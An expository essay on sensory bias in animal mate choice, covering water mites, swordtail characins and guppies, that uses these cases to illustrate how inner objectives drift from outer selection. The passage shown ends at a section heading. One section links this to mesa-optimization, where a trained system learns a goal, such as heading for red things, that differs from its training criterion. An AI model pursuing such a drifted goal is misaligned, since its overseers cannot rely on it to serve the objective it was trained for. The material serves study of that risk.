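# Sensory bias in evolution as evidence on how inner objectives drift from outer selection

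## Selection, preferences and the sensory bias hypothesis

A sensory bias is a responsiveness to certain stimuli that arose outside mate choice but affects it as a by-product. The guppy, a small freshwater fish of Trinidad and northeastern South America, is a much-studied example. Female guppies generally prefer males with large, strongly coloured orange spots. Both sexes also crowd around and eat the orange fruits that fall into their forest streams. Rodd, Hughes and colleagues (2002), in *A possible non-sexual origin of mate preference*, proposed that a visual system that picks out orange food also picks out orange males. A female who approaches a courting male may therefore be showing, partly, a response that evolved for finding fruit.

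Natural selection keeps or discards inherited designs according to how many surviving offspring their bearers leave. A female guppy perceives colour but not this criterion. If the hypothesis is right, colour was a good enough guide because a bright orange object in a food-poor stream was often worth eating. Outer selection is a process that keeps some designs and discards others by a criterion. An inner objective is what the selected creature or system itself responds to or pursues, which may differ from that criterion. For the guppy, the criterion is surviving offspring and the inner objective is something like "approach orange".

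A male with orange spots has the colour of the fruit but not its sugar and protein. For the hypothesis to hold, it is enough that orange makes the female more interested in whatever carries it; she does not have to mistake the male for a fruit. Her attraction to the colour cannot tell us whether mating with him leaves her with more offspring or fewer.

### Bias, exploitation, trap and drive

Researchers studying very different animals developed the sensory bias hypothesis over about a decade, under several names. Mary Jane West-Eberhard, in a 1984 chapter on insect communication, argued that males could draw on responses that females already had for other purposes. Michael Ryan wrote of "sensory exploitation" in 1990, from work on the calls of the túngara frog. The same year, Alexandra Basolo reported that female swordtail fish's preference for males with a sword, a long extension of the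 tail fin, was older than the sword. John Endler set out "sensory drive" in 1992, and John Christy, who studied fiddler crabs, made the case for "sensory traps" in 1995. Ryan later recalled, in Nautilus' *The Mate Selection Trapdoor*, that this account of sexual beauty was virtually unknown before 1990, though West-Eberhard had made a similar argument in 1984.

Sensory exploitation is the evolution of a signal that works by triggering an existing sensory bias in the receiver, the animal that perceives the signal and responds to it. The signal evolves in the signallers over generations, as males with more effective signals father more young. It is often an ornament, a trait such as a colour patch that makes its bearer more attractive to mates. A bias can exist for a very long time with no ornament to trigger it.

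A sensory trap is a narrower concept, in which a signal imitates a specific stimulus, such as prey, and draws the response that belongs to that stimulus. Some male fiddler crabs build mud pillars beside their burrows, and the pillars resemble the upright objects that crabs run to for cover. A túngara frog's call, by contrast, suits the female's hearing without imitating anything in particular. Because a sensory trap imitates a specific stimulus, researchers can present that stimulus and the signal separately in the laboratory and test whether the receiver responds to both in the same way.

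Sensory drive describes a loop of causes. Suppose a fish population moves into murkier water. Selection for finding food and spotting predators alters the eyes and the brain. The altered senses change which males a female notices most, those males get more matings, and male colours shift. Predators see the colours too, so males do better if they display at places and times where females see them well and predators see them badly. That choice of place changes the light in which the fish feed and watch for danger, which in turn changes the selection on their senses. Each of these changes can happen at its own speed. Sensory bias and exploitation cover the part of the loop that runs from senses to preference to ornament, but the senses go on evolving after the ornament appears.

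Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. *Sensory Exploitation Hypothesis* (Taylor and Hunter, 2016), an entry in the Encyclopedia of Evolutionary Psychological Science, lists sensory bias, sensory drive and sensory trap as synonyms. *The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias* (Frame and Servedio, 2012) applies "sensory bias" to any case in which females respond to a male signal because their sensory systems were already suited to that kind of stimulation. This includes males that mimic food and males that are merely bright or loud.

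All versions of the hypothesis assume that the bias came before the signal. Researchers cannot run behavioural experiments on extinct ancestors. As *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches* explains, they instead test living relatives, including species that lack the ornament, and infer from the pattern of results what the ancestor probably preferred.

### Adaptive biases and hidden preferences

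Frame and Servedio divide sensory biases by origin, following the biologist Göran Arnqvist. Adaptive biases evolved under natural selection as responses to particular stimuli, such as food or signs of a predator, and male traits later came to target them. Hidden preferences are side effects of how a nervous system works, and selection never favoured them in any setting.

Hidden preferences can arise as a side effect of telling stimuli apart. Any mechanism that separates one class of stimuli from another will respond somehow to stimuli outside both classes, and that response need not be indifference. Hidden preferences can also arise by chance. *The evolution of mating preferences for genetic attractiveness and quality* (Henshaw, Fromhage and Jones, 2022) describes simulations of populations of 1,000 animals over a million generations, in which females could inherit preferences for ornaments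 that no male yet had. Those preferences had no effect on anyone's reproduction, so they drifted at random, and some became strong. When a mutation produced a matching ornament, the hidden preference immediately began to affect mate choice.

How long a bias is likely to last depends on which of the two origins it has. An adaptive bias may still serve its original function, in which case a female who loses it eats less or dies sooner. Selection outside mating will then tend to preserve the bias even if it leads females to poor mates. A hidden preference has no such function, so it might disappear as soon as it reduces fitness, unless it follows so directly from the basic workings of the eye or ear that no small mutation can remove it. Some biases fall in between, such as those that once had a function but no longer do.

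Some of these biases may have evolved in mate choice itself rather than in response to food or danger. *Why do ovigerous females approach courting males*, a study of fiddler crabs, raises this possibility, though it also states that there is overwhelming evidence that biases from other settings shape mate choice. The order is uncertain even for guppies. Grether, Kolluru and colleagues (2005), in *Carotenoid availability affects the development of a colour-based mate preference*, thought it likely that the attraction to orange objects came before the mate preference but could not rule out the reverse.

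### Rival explanations of mate preference

Biologists have several other accounts of why a female would prefer one male to another.

On the direct-benefits account, choosy females survive better or raise more young because the preferred male brings food, guards a territory or carries fewer parasites. These benefits do not depend on the genes their offspring inherit. On the good-genes account, the ornament is correlated with inherited health or vigour, so a female who chooses by it has sturdier offspring. The ornament is then an honest signal, meaning that on average it gives the receiver true and useful information about the signaller.

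Fisherian runaway, named after the geneticist Ronald Fisher, needs neither. Females that prefer an ornament mate with males that have it, and their young inherit genes for both the preference and the ornament. *Darwin Versus Wallace* describes how the ornament's mating advantage then spreads the preference too, and each exaggerates the other until the ornament's harm to survival stops the process. The only benefit to the choosy female is attractive sons. The sexual conflict account starts from the fact that what raises a male's reproductive success can lower his mate's. On this view, much courtship is an attempt to exploit female biases, and some apparent choosiness is resistance to it.

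None of these explanations excludes sensory bias, which mainly explains how a preference begins, while the others mostly explain what happens to it afterwards. Henshaw and colleagues make this point, and their simulations show the causes operating together. Ornaments that stood out more to females evolved more often, and so did ornaments that reflected male quality. Females almost stopped searching for mates with purely arbitrary ornaments once the model's search cost exceeded one ten-thousandth, but ornaments that reflected quality sustained searching at costs up to a hundred times higher. When both kinds were present, the arbitrary ones flourished too, because females were already searching for the informative ones. A preference that brings a female little benefit can apparently persist if the searching it depends on benefits her in another way.

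### One gene, two responses

How closely a mate preference stays linked to the behaviour it came from depends partly on genes. Pleiotropy means that one gene affects two or more traits. A gene variant that makes a fish's retina more sensitive to orange, for example, will probably affect both feeding and mating, because the fish uses the same eyes for both.

Genetic correlation is the degree to which inherited differences in one trait go with inherited differences in another. If guppy families that are keen on orange food also produce daughters that are keen on orange males, the two attractions have a positive genetic correlation. One cause is pleiotropy, in which the same gene affects both traits. Another is non-random mating, which produces the correlation in Fisherian runaway because offspring inherit genes for both the ornament and the preference. Reproduction reshuffles separate genes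 in every generation, so a correlation that comes from mating patterns fades once those patterns stop renewing it. A correlation that comes from pleiotropy can last until other genetic changes make the two traits partly independent.

A correlated response is a change in one trait caused by selection on a genetically correlated trait. For example, a breeder might keep only the guppies that peck most at orange objects. If this pecking is strongly genetically correlated with female attraction to orange males, the breeder will end up with females that are more attracted to orange males, even though the breeder didn't select for mate choice. Selection on mate choice can also change how the fish respond to food.

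Grether and colleagues describe three possible fates for a preference that began as a by-product. Selection outside mating may constrain the preference, so that it cannot evolve to match what would be best in a mate. The preference may decouple from its original function, which means that two responses that once went together evolve separate control. Or selection on mate choice may change the underlying bias along with the preference. They treat these as points on a continuum, and a real population could show some of each.

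### Base objective and mesa-objective

The distinction between outer selection and inner objective closely resembles one in machine learning. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses "base objective" for the criterion by which a training process chooses among candidate systems. Sometimes the resulting system itself searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on a criterion of its own, called the "mesa-objective" (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*). For example, a program trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to head for doors or for red things, and its record in training fits both. Hubinger and colleagues also use evolution as an illustration, with genetic fitness as the base objective and the human brain as a searcher with its own goals, though they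 do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. A mate preference fits the scheme only loosely, because a mesa-objective requires an internal search. A female fish that approaches orange may just be following a rule that worked for her ancestors, which is how Hubinger and colleagues describe most organisms. Their term "behavioral objective", the goal that an animal's or a machine's behavior appears to serve, fits better. "Inner objective" covers both simple rules and explicit goals, so it can include a mate preference even if that preference is only a simple rule.

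### Stability, modularity and exploitability

Three questions apply to every borrowed preference, and the first is whether it has been stable. The best evidence comes from comparing related species. If they still show the preference long after their lineages split, including species whose males have carried the ornament for a long time, it has lasted. If it is weak wherever the ornament is old, it probably eroded. A preference can survive because it helps the female, because she cannot lose it without losing something more valuable, because it barely reduces her fitness, or because too little time has passed. Ryan, writing in Nautilus, emphasizes the ratio of harm to benefit and how that ratio changes through time, so we learn rather little from finding that a preference is stable until someone has measured the harm.

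A preference is modular if it can change without changing the behaviour it came from. Researchers can test this by measuring both responses, such as those to food and to mates, across many families, populations or species. If the feeding response to an ornament has weakened in even one lineage while the sexual response has stayed the same, the two can separate. If they rise and fall together in every group measured, they have not separated yet, but they might still be able to. Selection experiments would be a stronger test, because researchers can select on one response and measure whether the other changes.

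Exploitability concerns who gains and who loses when a signal triggers a preference. The terms "exploitation" and "trap" imply that the receiver is worse off, but they only describe how the signal works. A female who finds a male quickly because he resembles something she already looks for spends less time exposed to predators and has more time to feed. Testing whether receivers gain or lose requires comparing survival, feeding and offspring between females that respond to the signal and females that do not, or between females that meet the signal and females from whom an experimenter has withheld it. This is laborious, but counting matings is no substitute because it measures what the male gains.

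An inner objective can drift in several senses. The preference itself may change, so that a guppy's distant descendants care less about orange than she did. The preference may stay the same while the environment changes, as when the fruit trees disappear and orange no longer leads to food. Or another party may come to trigger the response, as male guppies do when they evolve orange spots. This happens across generations, without any individual male learning to trigger the response. Geneticists already use "drift" for chance changes in the frequency of gene variants, and drift in that sense moved the latent preferences in the simulations by Henshaw and colleagues.

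An evolving signaller is part of a changing environment, but it deserves separate treatment because the change has a direction. Male ornaments evolve towards whatever draws the strongest response from females, because the males that draw it father more young, and the ornaments can keep evolving if the females change. When a tree falls, no such process steers the result towards whatever would most mislead a guppy. Neither the loss of the trees nor the arrival of the spots need alter a female's attraction to orange, so a researcher who measured only that attraction over generations could find it stable while the number of offspring she gained from it fell.

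## Males that imitate prey: water mites and swordtail characins

When a male's signal imitates prey, researchers can feed the female to test whether she is responding to it as food. A meal should make her less interested if she is hunting, but there is no clear reason it would if she is looking for a mate. Biologists have tried this on a water mite and a small tropical fish, and in both species hungry females responded more strongly than fed ones.

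### How the mite hunts and courts

*Neumania papillator* is a freshwater mite about half a millimetre long. Both sexes are ambush predators. A hunting female grips a water plant with her four hind legs and holds her four front legs out into the water, a posture known as the net stance. Her eyes cannot form images, so she finds her prey, small crustaceans called copepods, by the vibrations they make as they swim. When she feels vibrations, she turns towards the source and clutches at it.

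Heather Proctor, then at the University of Toronto, described the species' courtship in 1991. Males walk and swim in search of females. When a male detects a female's chemical trace, he circles slowly, trembling his first and second legs near her. If she is in the net stance, she turns towards him and often clutches him, but this does not injure him and he continues courting. He deposits 6 to 18 sperm packets in front of her, then fans his fourth pair of legs over them for about a minute. The fanning drives a current across the packets towards her, which probably carries pheromones. A receptive female rubs the underside of her abdomen over the packets and later takes up the sperm.

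The female's clutch is useful to the male because he cannot see her either. Chemical traces linger on a perch after a female leaves, and Proctor saw males tremble at recently deserted perches, but they never deposited sperm packets there. Proctor suggested that a male uses the female's turn and clutch to detect that she is present and directly in front of him.

Proctor hypothesised that the male's trembling imitates a swimming copepod. *The Evolution of Mate Preferences, Sensory Biases, and Indicator Traits* (Grether 2010), a review of how preferences evolve, reports that the male vibrates his legs at a frequency that mimics copepods. This is only modest evidence by itself. Mites and copepods are both tiny animals moving thin limbs through water, so their vibrations might overlap even if selection had never favoured a resemblance. But the match does make it plausible that a female who hunts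 by vibration would respond to a trembling male as she would to food.

### Hungry females and fed females

Proctor then compared fed and unfed captive females. The unfed females turned towards courting males and clutched them significantly more often, as the hunting hypothesis predicts. If clutching were a mating response, one might have expected well-fed females to do it more, since they have more to put into eggs and therefore, if anything, more use for sperm.

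The female mite makes the same movements, from the same posture, towards a male as towards a copepod, and hunting explains this without further assumptions. Hungry mites could also just react more to everything. Ruling that out completely would require testing whether hungry females also clutch at a third stimulus that resembles neither prey nor a mate.

A hunger test can show what controls a response now, but it is much less informative about how the response originated. A mating response that began as feeding might since have come under separate control, as seems to have happened in some goodeid fish, and hunger would then no longer affect it. Proctor's result is therefore mainly evidence about modularity. In this mite, the clutch that brings a male and female together still varies with hunger.

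Misdirected hunting seems to explain only part of the female's behaviour during courtship. Females stopped behaving as predators and began to court only after they had received the male's chemical signals. Virgin females also stayed with courting males for longer than mated females did, which hunger does not obviously explain. The female seems to have a separate mating response, set off by chemicals, and the male's trembling seems only to get him into a position to trigger it.

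### Which came first, the net stance or the trembling?

If trembling exploits a way of hunting, that way of hunting should have evolved first. Proctor (1992), in *Sensory exploitation and the evolution of male mating behaviour*, tested this by building a family tree of *N. papillator*, nine other species from its family and three species from outside it, using 28 features of body and behaviour. She then marked which species hunt in the net stance and which have trembling males, and looked for the history that required the fewest evolutionary changes.

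Two histories fit the evidence equally well. In one, the net stance evolved before trembling, as sensory exploitation predicts, and trembling then evolved twice. In the other, both traits appeared in the common ancestor of *Neumania* and a closely related group, *Unionicola*. A family tree cannot show which of two changes came first when both fall on the same branch, so this second history is compatible with exploitation but also with trembling having come first.

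The tree did not show trembling to be clearly older than the net stance, a result that would have counted heavily against the hypothesis. The support is still thin, because even the favourable history includes only two origins of trembling, both in one family of mites.

There is also a more basic reason, independent of the tree, to think the hunting is older than the trembling. An ambush predator that cannot see images has to find its prey somehow, whether or not males tremble. The first male to tremble near a hunting female could rely on her trying to eat, so she needed no special taste for trembling. It is unclear whether trembling had an earlier use, such as stirring the water.

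Grether describes the female's response as apparently just an unmodified adaptation for ambushing prey, but "unmodified" goes a little beyond the evidence. Supporting it would require showing that *N. papillator* females react to vibrations the same way as females of related species whose males never tremble. If females had evolved to be slightly more cautious about vibrations in the range that males produce, neither the hunger test nor the family tree would have detected the change.

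Grether also expects that preferences that start as sensory biases will usually evolve according to how they help or harm the animal in mating. If the female mite's response has not changed, clutching a male may do her almost no harm, or she may be unable to ignore males without also missing copepods. Proctor's experiments don't show which explanation is right.

### The characin's lure

The swordtail characin, *Corynopoma riisei*, is a small fish from Trinidad and Venezuela. It is not one of the swordtails in which Basolo studied the preference for a long tail. The male has a thin thread growing from each gill cover, with a grey-black, bean-shaped flag at the end. He swims with the flags held against his body, but when he courts a female, he extends one at a right angle in front of her, and she bites at it.

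*Male characins fish for females with ant-shaped body parts* (Yong, 2012) explains that characins fertilise their eggs internally, but the male has no organ for penetrating the female, so he has to bump into her in just the right place. While she bites at the flag, he moves alongside and inseminates her. Imitating prey helps the male with positioning, as it does in the mite.

Characins eat insects that fall into the water from overhanging plants. Tree-dwelling ants make up about half of the diet on average, but the share ranges from 10 to 75 per cent between populations. This share depends largely on stream width, because wider streams have more overhanging plants and so more ants fall within reach. If the flag works by looking like food, it should look more like an ant where females eat more ants.

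Niclas Kolm, Göran Arnqvist and two colleagues tested this in 2012 with fish from 17 streams around Trinidad. They measured the shape of the males' flags and examined the females' gut contents. Where females had eaten more ants, the flags were more tapered and curved towards the far end. This shape is closer to the narrow-waisted outline of an ant than to the plain oval of a beetle, the characins' second most common food.

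A correlation across 17 streams could have other explanations. Light, predators and water flow may all vary with stream width, and closely related populations may have similar flags simply because of shared ancestry. Males in ant-rich streams presumably eat more ants themselves, so measurements of wild fish cannot rule out that diet affects how a flag grows.

In the second half of the study, the team took captive-raised females that had never seen an ant, fed them either ants or other insects, and then presented them with males from different streams. The females that had eaten ants were more likely to attack the flags of males from ant-eating populations. Those males may well have differed from the others in size or vigour, but that should have made them more attractive to all the females, whatever their diet. Eating ants could plausibly make a female keener on something shaped like an ant,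 but there is no obvious reason it would make her keener on vigorous males.

The researchers explain this by a search image, a heightened readiness to notice objects that look like food the animal has recently found. On this account, females inherit a tendency to learn what local food looks like rather than an attraction to ants, and males in each population have evolved flags that match the food females there usually learn to recognize.

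### Training females on coloured food

Colour is easier to test in isolation than shape, because an experimenter can dye the food and the flag without changing anything else. Amcoff, Lindqvist and Kolm (2015), in *Females trained on red food prefer red male ornaments*, fed some females red food and others the standard green food. Males vary greatly in how often they display, which could have hidden any effect of colour, so the team measured the females' responses in three ways. They first showed the females a video animation of males with normal and with red flags. Then they put real males with artificially reddened flags into a box that held them in the display position. Finally, they released the males to interact freely with the females.

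Each method makes up for a weakness in another. A video shows every female exactly the same display, but it can't replace a live fish. A restrained male is live but cannot court properly. A free male can court fully, but he can also display more to some females than to others. Amcoff and colleagues found that the females' preference for the flag changed quickly and strongly with their recent diet. In a separate experiment with artificial flags, ten days of coloured food markedly shifted which colour the females preferred.

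Red was a good choice because male characins have grey-black flags, so a special attraction to red flags is unlikely to have evolved through mating with red-flagged males. The preference must therefore have come largely from the food.

Familiarity is a possible alternative explanation. A female raised on green food may be wary of a red flag simply because it is strange to her, while a female who has been eating red pellets for days has lost that wariness. Training would then change which flags she approaches without making her treat any of them as food. Testing females at different levels of hunger helps separate the two explanations. *Does female feeding motivation affect the response to a food-mimicking male ornament* (Amcoff and Kolm, 2013) reports that unfed females responded more strongly to the flag than fed females did, and also had a stronger preference for large flags. The size preference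 is the stronger evidence that females treat the flag as food, because general restlessness could make a hungry fish bite more but would not obviously make her choosier about size, whereas a hungry animal choosing food has good reason to go for the bigger item. Amcoff's doctoral thesis, *Fishing for Females Sensory Exploitation in the Swordtail Characin*, also concludes from the experiments on food type and food quantity together that females do appear to relate the flag to a food item.

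However, females in the same hunger study did not discriminate between artificial flags with damaged and undamaged shapes. If fine details of outline matter enough for selection to have produced ant-like flags in ant-rich streams, one might expect a damaged flag to do worse. Perhaps a damaged flag is still ant-like enough, or perhaps shape matters only to a female who has recently been eating ants. Shape may also have a real but very small effect, since selection acting over thousands of matings can respond to a difference that a laboratory experiment would miss.

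Besides displaying the flag, males zigzag in front of females, and courtship can last several days. Males that court more intensely get a stronger response to the flag, make more mating attempts and face less aggression. When researchers measured courtship behaviour and body features together, the body features did not correlate with how females responded. According to the thesis, the relative importance of the different signals may also depend on the female's motivation. The ant-shaped lure therefore helps males attract females, but probably less than the fishing comparison suggests.

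### A fixed target and a moving one

The mite and the characin have different inner objectives, though both grew out of feeding. The mite's objective is roughly "clutch whatever vibrates like a copepod". Nothing in Proctor's work suggests that a female has to learn this, and it can stay the same as long as copepods keep swimming the same way. A male's trembling, at the right frequency, should work on any hungry female in the net stance.

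The characin's rule is closer to "bite whatever looks like the food you have been finding". This rule may be just as stable as the mite's, but its targets can change within a couple of weeks. Two sisters raised on different food can end up attracted to different flags. Experience affects colour preferences in guppies too. A researcher who tested only the attraction to ant-shaped flags might conclude that the preference had drifted between two populations when only their diets differed.

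A female characin can change her search image in days, but a male can't change the shape of his flag, and the average shape in a population changes only over generations. A male therefore can't match his flag to the diet of the particular female in front of him. Selection can fit flags to the usual diet in a stream, but only if that diet stays much the same for long enough. Stream width largely determines the supply of ants, and it is stable over such periods. If ants were abundant one year and scarce the next, a flag shaped like an ant would often be out of date, and a more general food-like blob might do better. Learning therefore gives the female some protection against very precise imitation in an unpredictable environment, but almost none in a predictable one.

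Learning might also have let the female stop being fooled by the flag. Biting it never gets her food, so a fish that can learn from ten days of red pellets might be expected to give up after a few bites. The training experiments changed what females had eaten and then measured their responses to flags, but did not test whether a female becomes harder to fool after biting many flags. Since courtship can last for days, she presumably has plenty of chances to learn. Either she fails to, or she keeps biting for some other reason, perhaps because she has come to treat the flag partly as a signal from a mate.

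### What the female loses

The most obvious loss for a female mite that clutches a male is a wasted strike, which uses some energy and may make her miss a passing copepod. This loss is probably small. In another of Proctor's studies, starved males died on average 40 days before starved females, so a typical female can survive well over a month without eating. A few fruitless clutches are unlikely to starve her, though they could reduce the number of eggs she lays.

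Trembling can make a female turn and clutch, but she still controls whether she takes the sperm. The male leaves it on the plant, and she has to pick it up herself, which Proctor saw females do only some of the time. A virgin may well benefit overall from the encounter, since she needs sperm and no longer has to search for a male. The female most likely to lose out is a hungry one who already has all the sperm she can use. Her hunger makes her clutch, but she gets neither food nor anything else she needs. Proctor found no evidence that males deposit their sperm packets any less readily for females that have already mated.

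A female characin has more at stake than a female water mite, because the bite brings her to the spot where the male can inseminate her. The lure may therefore affect who fathers her offspring as well as how she spends her time. She could have weaker young if the males whose flags look like ants are otherwise poor mates, but if they are otherwise good mates, the lure does her no harm and may even help. Female characins are the dominant and more aggressive sex, and courtship lasts for days, which gives them ample opportunity to swim away. Both facts count against the idea that they are simply tricked into mating.

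None of the experiments described here measured any of this. The mite experiments recorded turning, clutching and sperm deposition, and the characin experiments recorded responses to flags and preferences between them. All of these measure the male's side of the exchange. To measure the female's side, a researcher could clip the flags off some male characins and compare females housed with them to females housed with intact males. For the mites, counting the copepods that females catch with and without trembling males nearby would be enough to start.

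What a female would lose by ignoring the signal is easier to guess. For example, if a female characin met 20 drifting ants for every ant-shaped flag, and becoming just wary enough to refuse the flag made her miss two of those ants, she would lose two meals to avoid one useless bite. She would do better to keep biting unless mating with that male was a serious mistake. Wariness would lose her the most food where ants make up three-quarters of the diet, and males in those streams have the most ant-like flags.

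## Guppies and orange fruit

To learn where female guppies' preference for orange spots on males came from, researchers have asked whether attraction to orange food and attraction to orange males vary together. A hunger test like those on the water mite and the characin would reveal little about the preference's origin, because a female guppy doesn't bite a male's spots. Trinidad is a good place to compare the two attractions because waterfalls and other barriers divide its guppies into many populations that rarely interbreed.

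One source of the orange fruit is the cabrehash tree. The fruit is rare, and its flesh contains carotenoids, the yellow-to-red pigments that animals have to get from food. Rodd and colleagues predicted that if the mate preference came from an attraction to such food, both males and females should be attracted to orange objects, even outside courtship. Females should also prefer orange males more strongly in populations that are more attracted to orange objects.

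### Painted discs in the stream

The team tested the first prediction with painted discs at eight sites in Trinidad. They laid one disc at a time on a leaf at the bottom of a pool, waited for the fish to return, and counted approaches and pecks for five minutes. Over 88 sessions, adult females pecked orange discs 117 times, red discs 68 times, green discs seven times, and black and yellow discs three times each. Males made 91 pecks, 88 of them at orange or red discs. Juveniles also pecked almost only at orange and red, and they were too young for mate choice to explain it.

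Females pecked orange more than red in total, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the bias seems to cover both colours. At one site, however, females approached the green disc more often than the orange one.

The guppies pecked at orange and red discs but mostly ignored green and black ones, which were just as strange. This is good evidence that they treat orange and red things as possible food, and aren't just curious about strange objects. It is much weaker evidence that fruit produced this tendency. A more direct test would compare streams that have fruit trees along them with otherwise similar streams that have none.

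### Six points, three comparisons

To test the second prediction, the team wanted to measure inherited differences between populations rather than the effects of diet, so they raised all 149 fish on the same brown food. The fish were grandchildren of wild guppies from six populations, two from each of three river systems. Each fish spent seven minutes alone in a tank with eight coloured discs.

Mate preference needed a separate experiment on the same populations. Females met males raised on a little, a moderate amount or a lot of carotenoid, which makes the orange of the spots more saturated. The researchers scored a male's attractiveness as the proportion of his courtship displays that a female answered with a sexual response. They then measured how steeply attractiveness rose with the pigment in his diet:

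attractiveness = *a* + *b* × log(carotenoid in the male's diet)

The slope *b* is the strength of the preference. Females in a population with a slope of zero would be indifferent to the pigment.

The more the females of a population pecked at orange discs, the steeper this slope was. Female pecking accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in mate preference between populations, and male pecking for 74 per cent. The male result is useful because a male that pecks at an orange disc is not showing a taste for orange mates. Pecks at red discs did not predict mate preference, so the correlation is unlikely to arise simply because some populations were livelier than others. The red result is a little odd, though, because the fish in the streams responded so similarly to red and orange.

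Six points can line up by luck, and these six represent only three independent comparisons, one per river. Rodd and colleagues subtracted the river's average from each population's score so that broad differences between rivers would not drive the result. This is a reasonable precaution, but with only two populations per river, the two adjusted scores are always equal and opposite. If one population scores 0.8 and its neighbour 0.4, their average is 0.6 and the adjusted scores are +0.2 and −0.2. The graph therefore plots each comparison twice.

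Rodd and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.0004 that a relationship this close with female pecking would arise by chance. Counting three comparisons instead of six points raises this to about 0.03. The same correction raises the probability for male pecking from 0.025 to about 0.14, which is weak evidence by itself. The 94 per cent also applies only to differences between neighbouring populations within a river, because the subtraction removed the differences between rivers.

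Grether and colleagues later added four populations, making five pairs. Female pecking then accounted for 86 per cent of the variation and male pecking for 63 per cent. With five comparisons, the probabilities of getting results this strong by chance are about 0.008 and 0.06, respectively. The link between females' attraction to orange objects and their mate preference is probably real, but somewhat weaker than the first result suggested.

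### Orange discs without orange mates

Tripp Trace, a stream that feeds the Arima River, seems to be an exception. John Endler and Anne Houde found in 1995 that females there apparently lacked a preference for orange males, yet the females that Rodd's team tested were strongly attracted to orange discs. Rodd and colleagues use this as evidence that the attraction to food came first. If it had developed from the mate preference, it would be hard to explain why it survived after the mate preference disappeared.

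The same observation is also evidence against a tight link, since the mate preference seems to have disappeared while the response to the discs remained. Tripp Trace was not among the six laboratory populations, so the 94 per cent figure excludes the clearest known exception. The preference may still exist there, however, because a weak mate preference is easy to miss, and Endler and Houde measured it separately from the disc tests.

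Male colour is also a problem for the simple account that attraction to orange objects drove the evolution of orange spots. If it did, the populations that pecked most should have the most orange males, but the correlation between female pecking and the average area of orange on males was −0.05. Six populations are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and spot area is different from saturation, which females had responded to in the mating tests.

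Predators also limit how colourful a male can be. *How to generate and test hypotheses about colour* (Kemp, Reznick and colleagues, 2023) describes male colour as a compromise between attracting females and avoiding predators. It also discusses Endler and Houde's survey of 11 populations from nine rivers, in which males in safer waters had become more colourful in ways that fitted local female preferences. Mate preference therefore does seem to influence male colour, but the longer connection, from an interest in orange objects to the amount of orange on males, does not show up.

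The evidence from related species is also mixed. In two species whose males normally have no orange, females preferred males of their own species that had an orange patch on the back fin, but the researchers had only two such males, and a tumour had caused one of the patches. Males of another relative, *Poecilia picta*, do have orange spots, but a study found no sign that females chose mates by them. Rodd and colleagues suggest that the bias is widespread in the group and sometimes disappears, perhaps where there is too little orange food to maintain it.

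### Breeding guppies to chase red

Wild populations can differ in two traits for separate reasons. For example, some Trinidadian streams are clear and others are tea-coloured, and the light might affect both which food is easiest to find and which males are easiest to see. A selection experiment largely avoids this problem.

Cole and Endler (2015), in *Artificial selection for food colour preferences*, bred guppies for five generations, selecting some lines for how readily they chased a moving red spot and others for how readily they chased a blue one. The red lines responded to selection, with a realized heritability (the offspring's gain divided by the parents' advantage) of 0.25 to 0.30. If the chosen parents chased red ten more times than the average fish, their offspring would chase it about two and a half to three more times than average.

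The blue lines never developed a significant tendency to chase blue, despite intense selection. Cole and Endler suspect this is because of how guppies detect motion. Selection can only work with responses the eye and brain can produce, and apparently these did not include a readiness to chase blue. The selected fish also changed their behaviour towards several colours, which suggests that selection had altered how their visual system compares colours, not just their interest in red.

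Selection on chasing carried over only partly to mating. Cole and Endler (2018), in *Change in male colouration associated with artificial selection on foraging colour preference*, found that male colours in the selected populations had changed in the expected direction, but that female preferences had changed only weakly. Their study provided the first experimental evidence that selecting on behaviour outside mating can affect male colour.

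It is puzzling that female preference changed less clearly than male colour, because sensory drive predicts that a change in feeding alters preference, which in turn alters colour. This may be partly because preference is harder to measure. A colour patch can be measured from a photograph, but a female's choices vary from one test to the next, so a real shift in preference could look weak in the tests and still affect which males bred in every generation.

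Male colour could also have changed without female preference playing a part. Cole and Endler mention colour avoidance, pleiotropy and social experience as alternatives to a shared sensory system. For instance, fish might have come to avoid one colour without becoming keener on another, or young females might have learned from the males they grew up with. Pleiotropy could link feeding behaviour directly to pigment. *Orange is the new aphrodisiac* (2025), a report from the University of British Columbia, makes this more plausible because it describes evidence that guppy colours come from the same cells that form the brain. Selection on behaviour might then change colour patterns even if females did not choose their mates.

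*Courtship diverges with foraging behaviour in artificially selected populations*, another study of the same populations, found that males from the populations selected to chase red courted less than males from the control or blue-selected populations. We would not expect this side effect from a shared taste for red. Selection for chasing evidently had wide effects, and the small change in female preference may be one of them. One reason to repeat the experiment with artificial neural networks is that simulated animals have no pigment cells or upbringing that could complicate the results.

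The selection lines therefore support a shared cause for the feeding and mating responses to orange, but one too weak to keep mate preference from changing. Over the long run, a weak genetic correlation lets selection on mating change a preference with little effect on feeding.

### When carotenoids run short

Grether and colleagues asked the reverse question of whether mate choice had changed the attraction to orange objects. Guppies get most of their carotenoids from algae, which grow best where sunlight gets through the forest canopy. Where algae are plentiful, most males can colour their spots well, so the spots are a poor guide to which males are healthy or good at finding food. The spots are a better guide where algae are scarce, so a female who chooses for quality should pay more attention to orange there.

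The team raised females from birth on either almost no carotenoids or plenty, and gave them either a lot of food or a third as much. The females then met groups of three males raised on different amounts of carotenoid, 285 males in all. As predicted, females raised on almost no carotenoids more strongly preferred the males with more pigment, but only if they had also grown up on little food.

In a separate test with 127 females and 128 males, the females raised without carotenoids also pecked more at orange discs. Diet did not affect how often males pecked them. Grether and colleagues consider this sex difference the most revealing result. If a shortage of carotenoids increased the attraction to orange because orange food supplies them, males should show the effect at least as clearly as females. Males need carotenoids for their own spots and their immune systems. They conclude that mate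 choice favoured a response to carotenoid shortage in females and that the attraction to orange objects changed along with it.

If this is right, influence has run in both directions, and the feeding response was not a fixed foundation.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. The difference between the sexes was statistically significant, but not overwhelmingly so (p = 0.03). Females also put carotenoids into their egg yolks, which might give them a nutritional reason, not shared by males, to seek orange food, although the team had no evidence that wild females run short of carotenoids. Food supply determined whether carotenoids affected mate preference but had no detectable influence on how they affected pecking, so the two responses did not change in quite the same way.

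It is more certain that at least part of the attraction to orange is innate. The females raised without carotenoids had eaten only pale brown food and had never been rewarded for approaching anything orange, yet they still pecked orange discs more than discs of any other colour.

### Can a female learn to like a colour through food?

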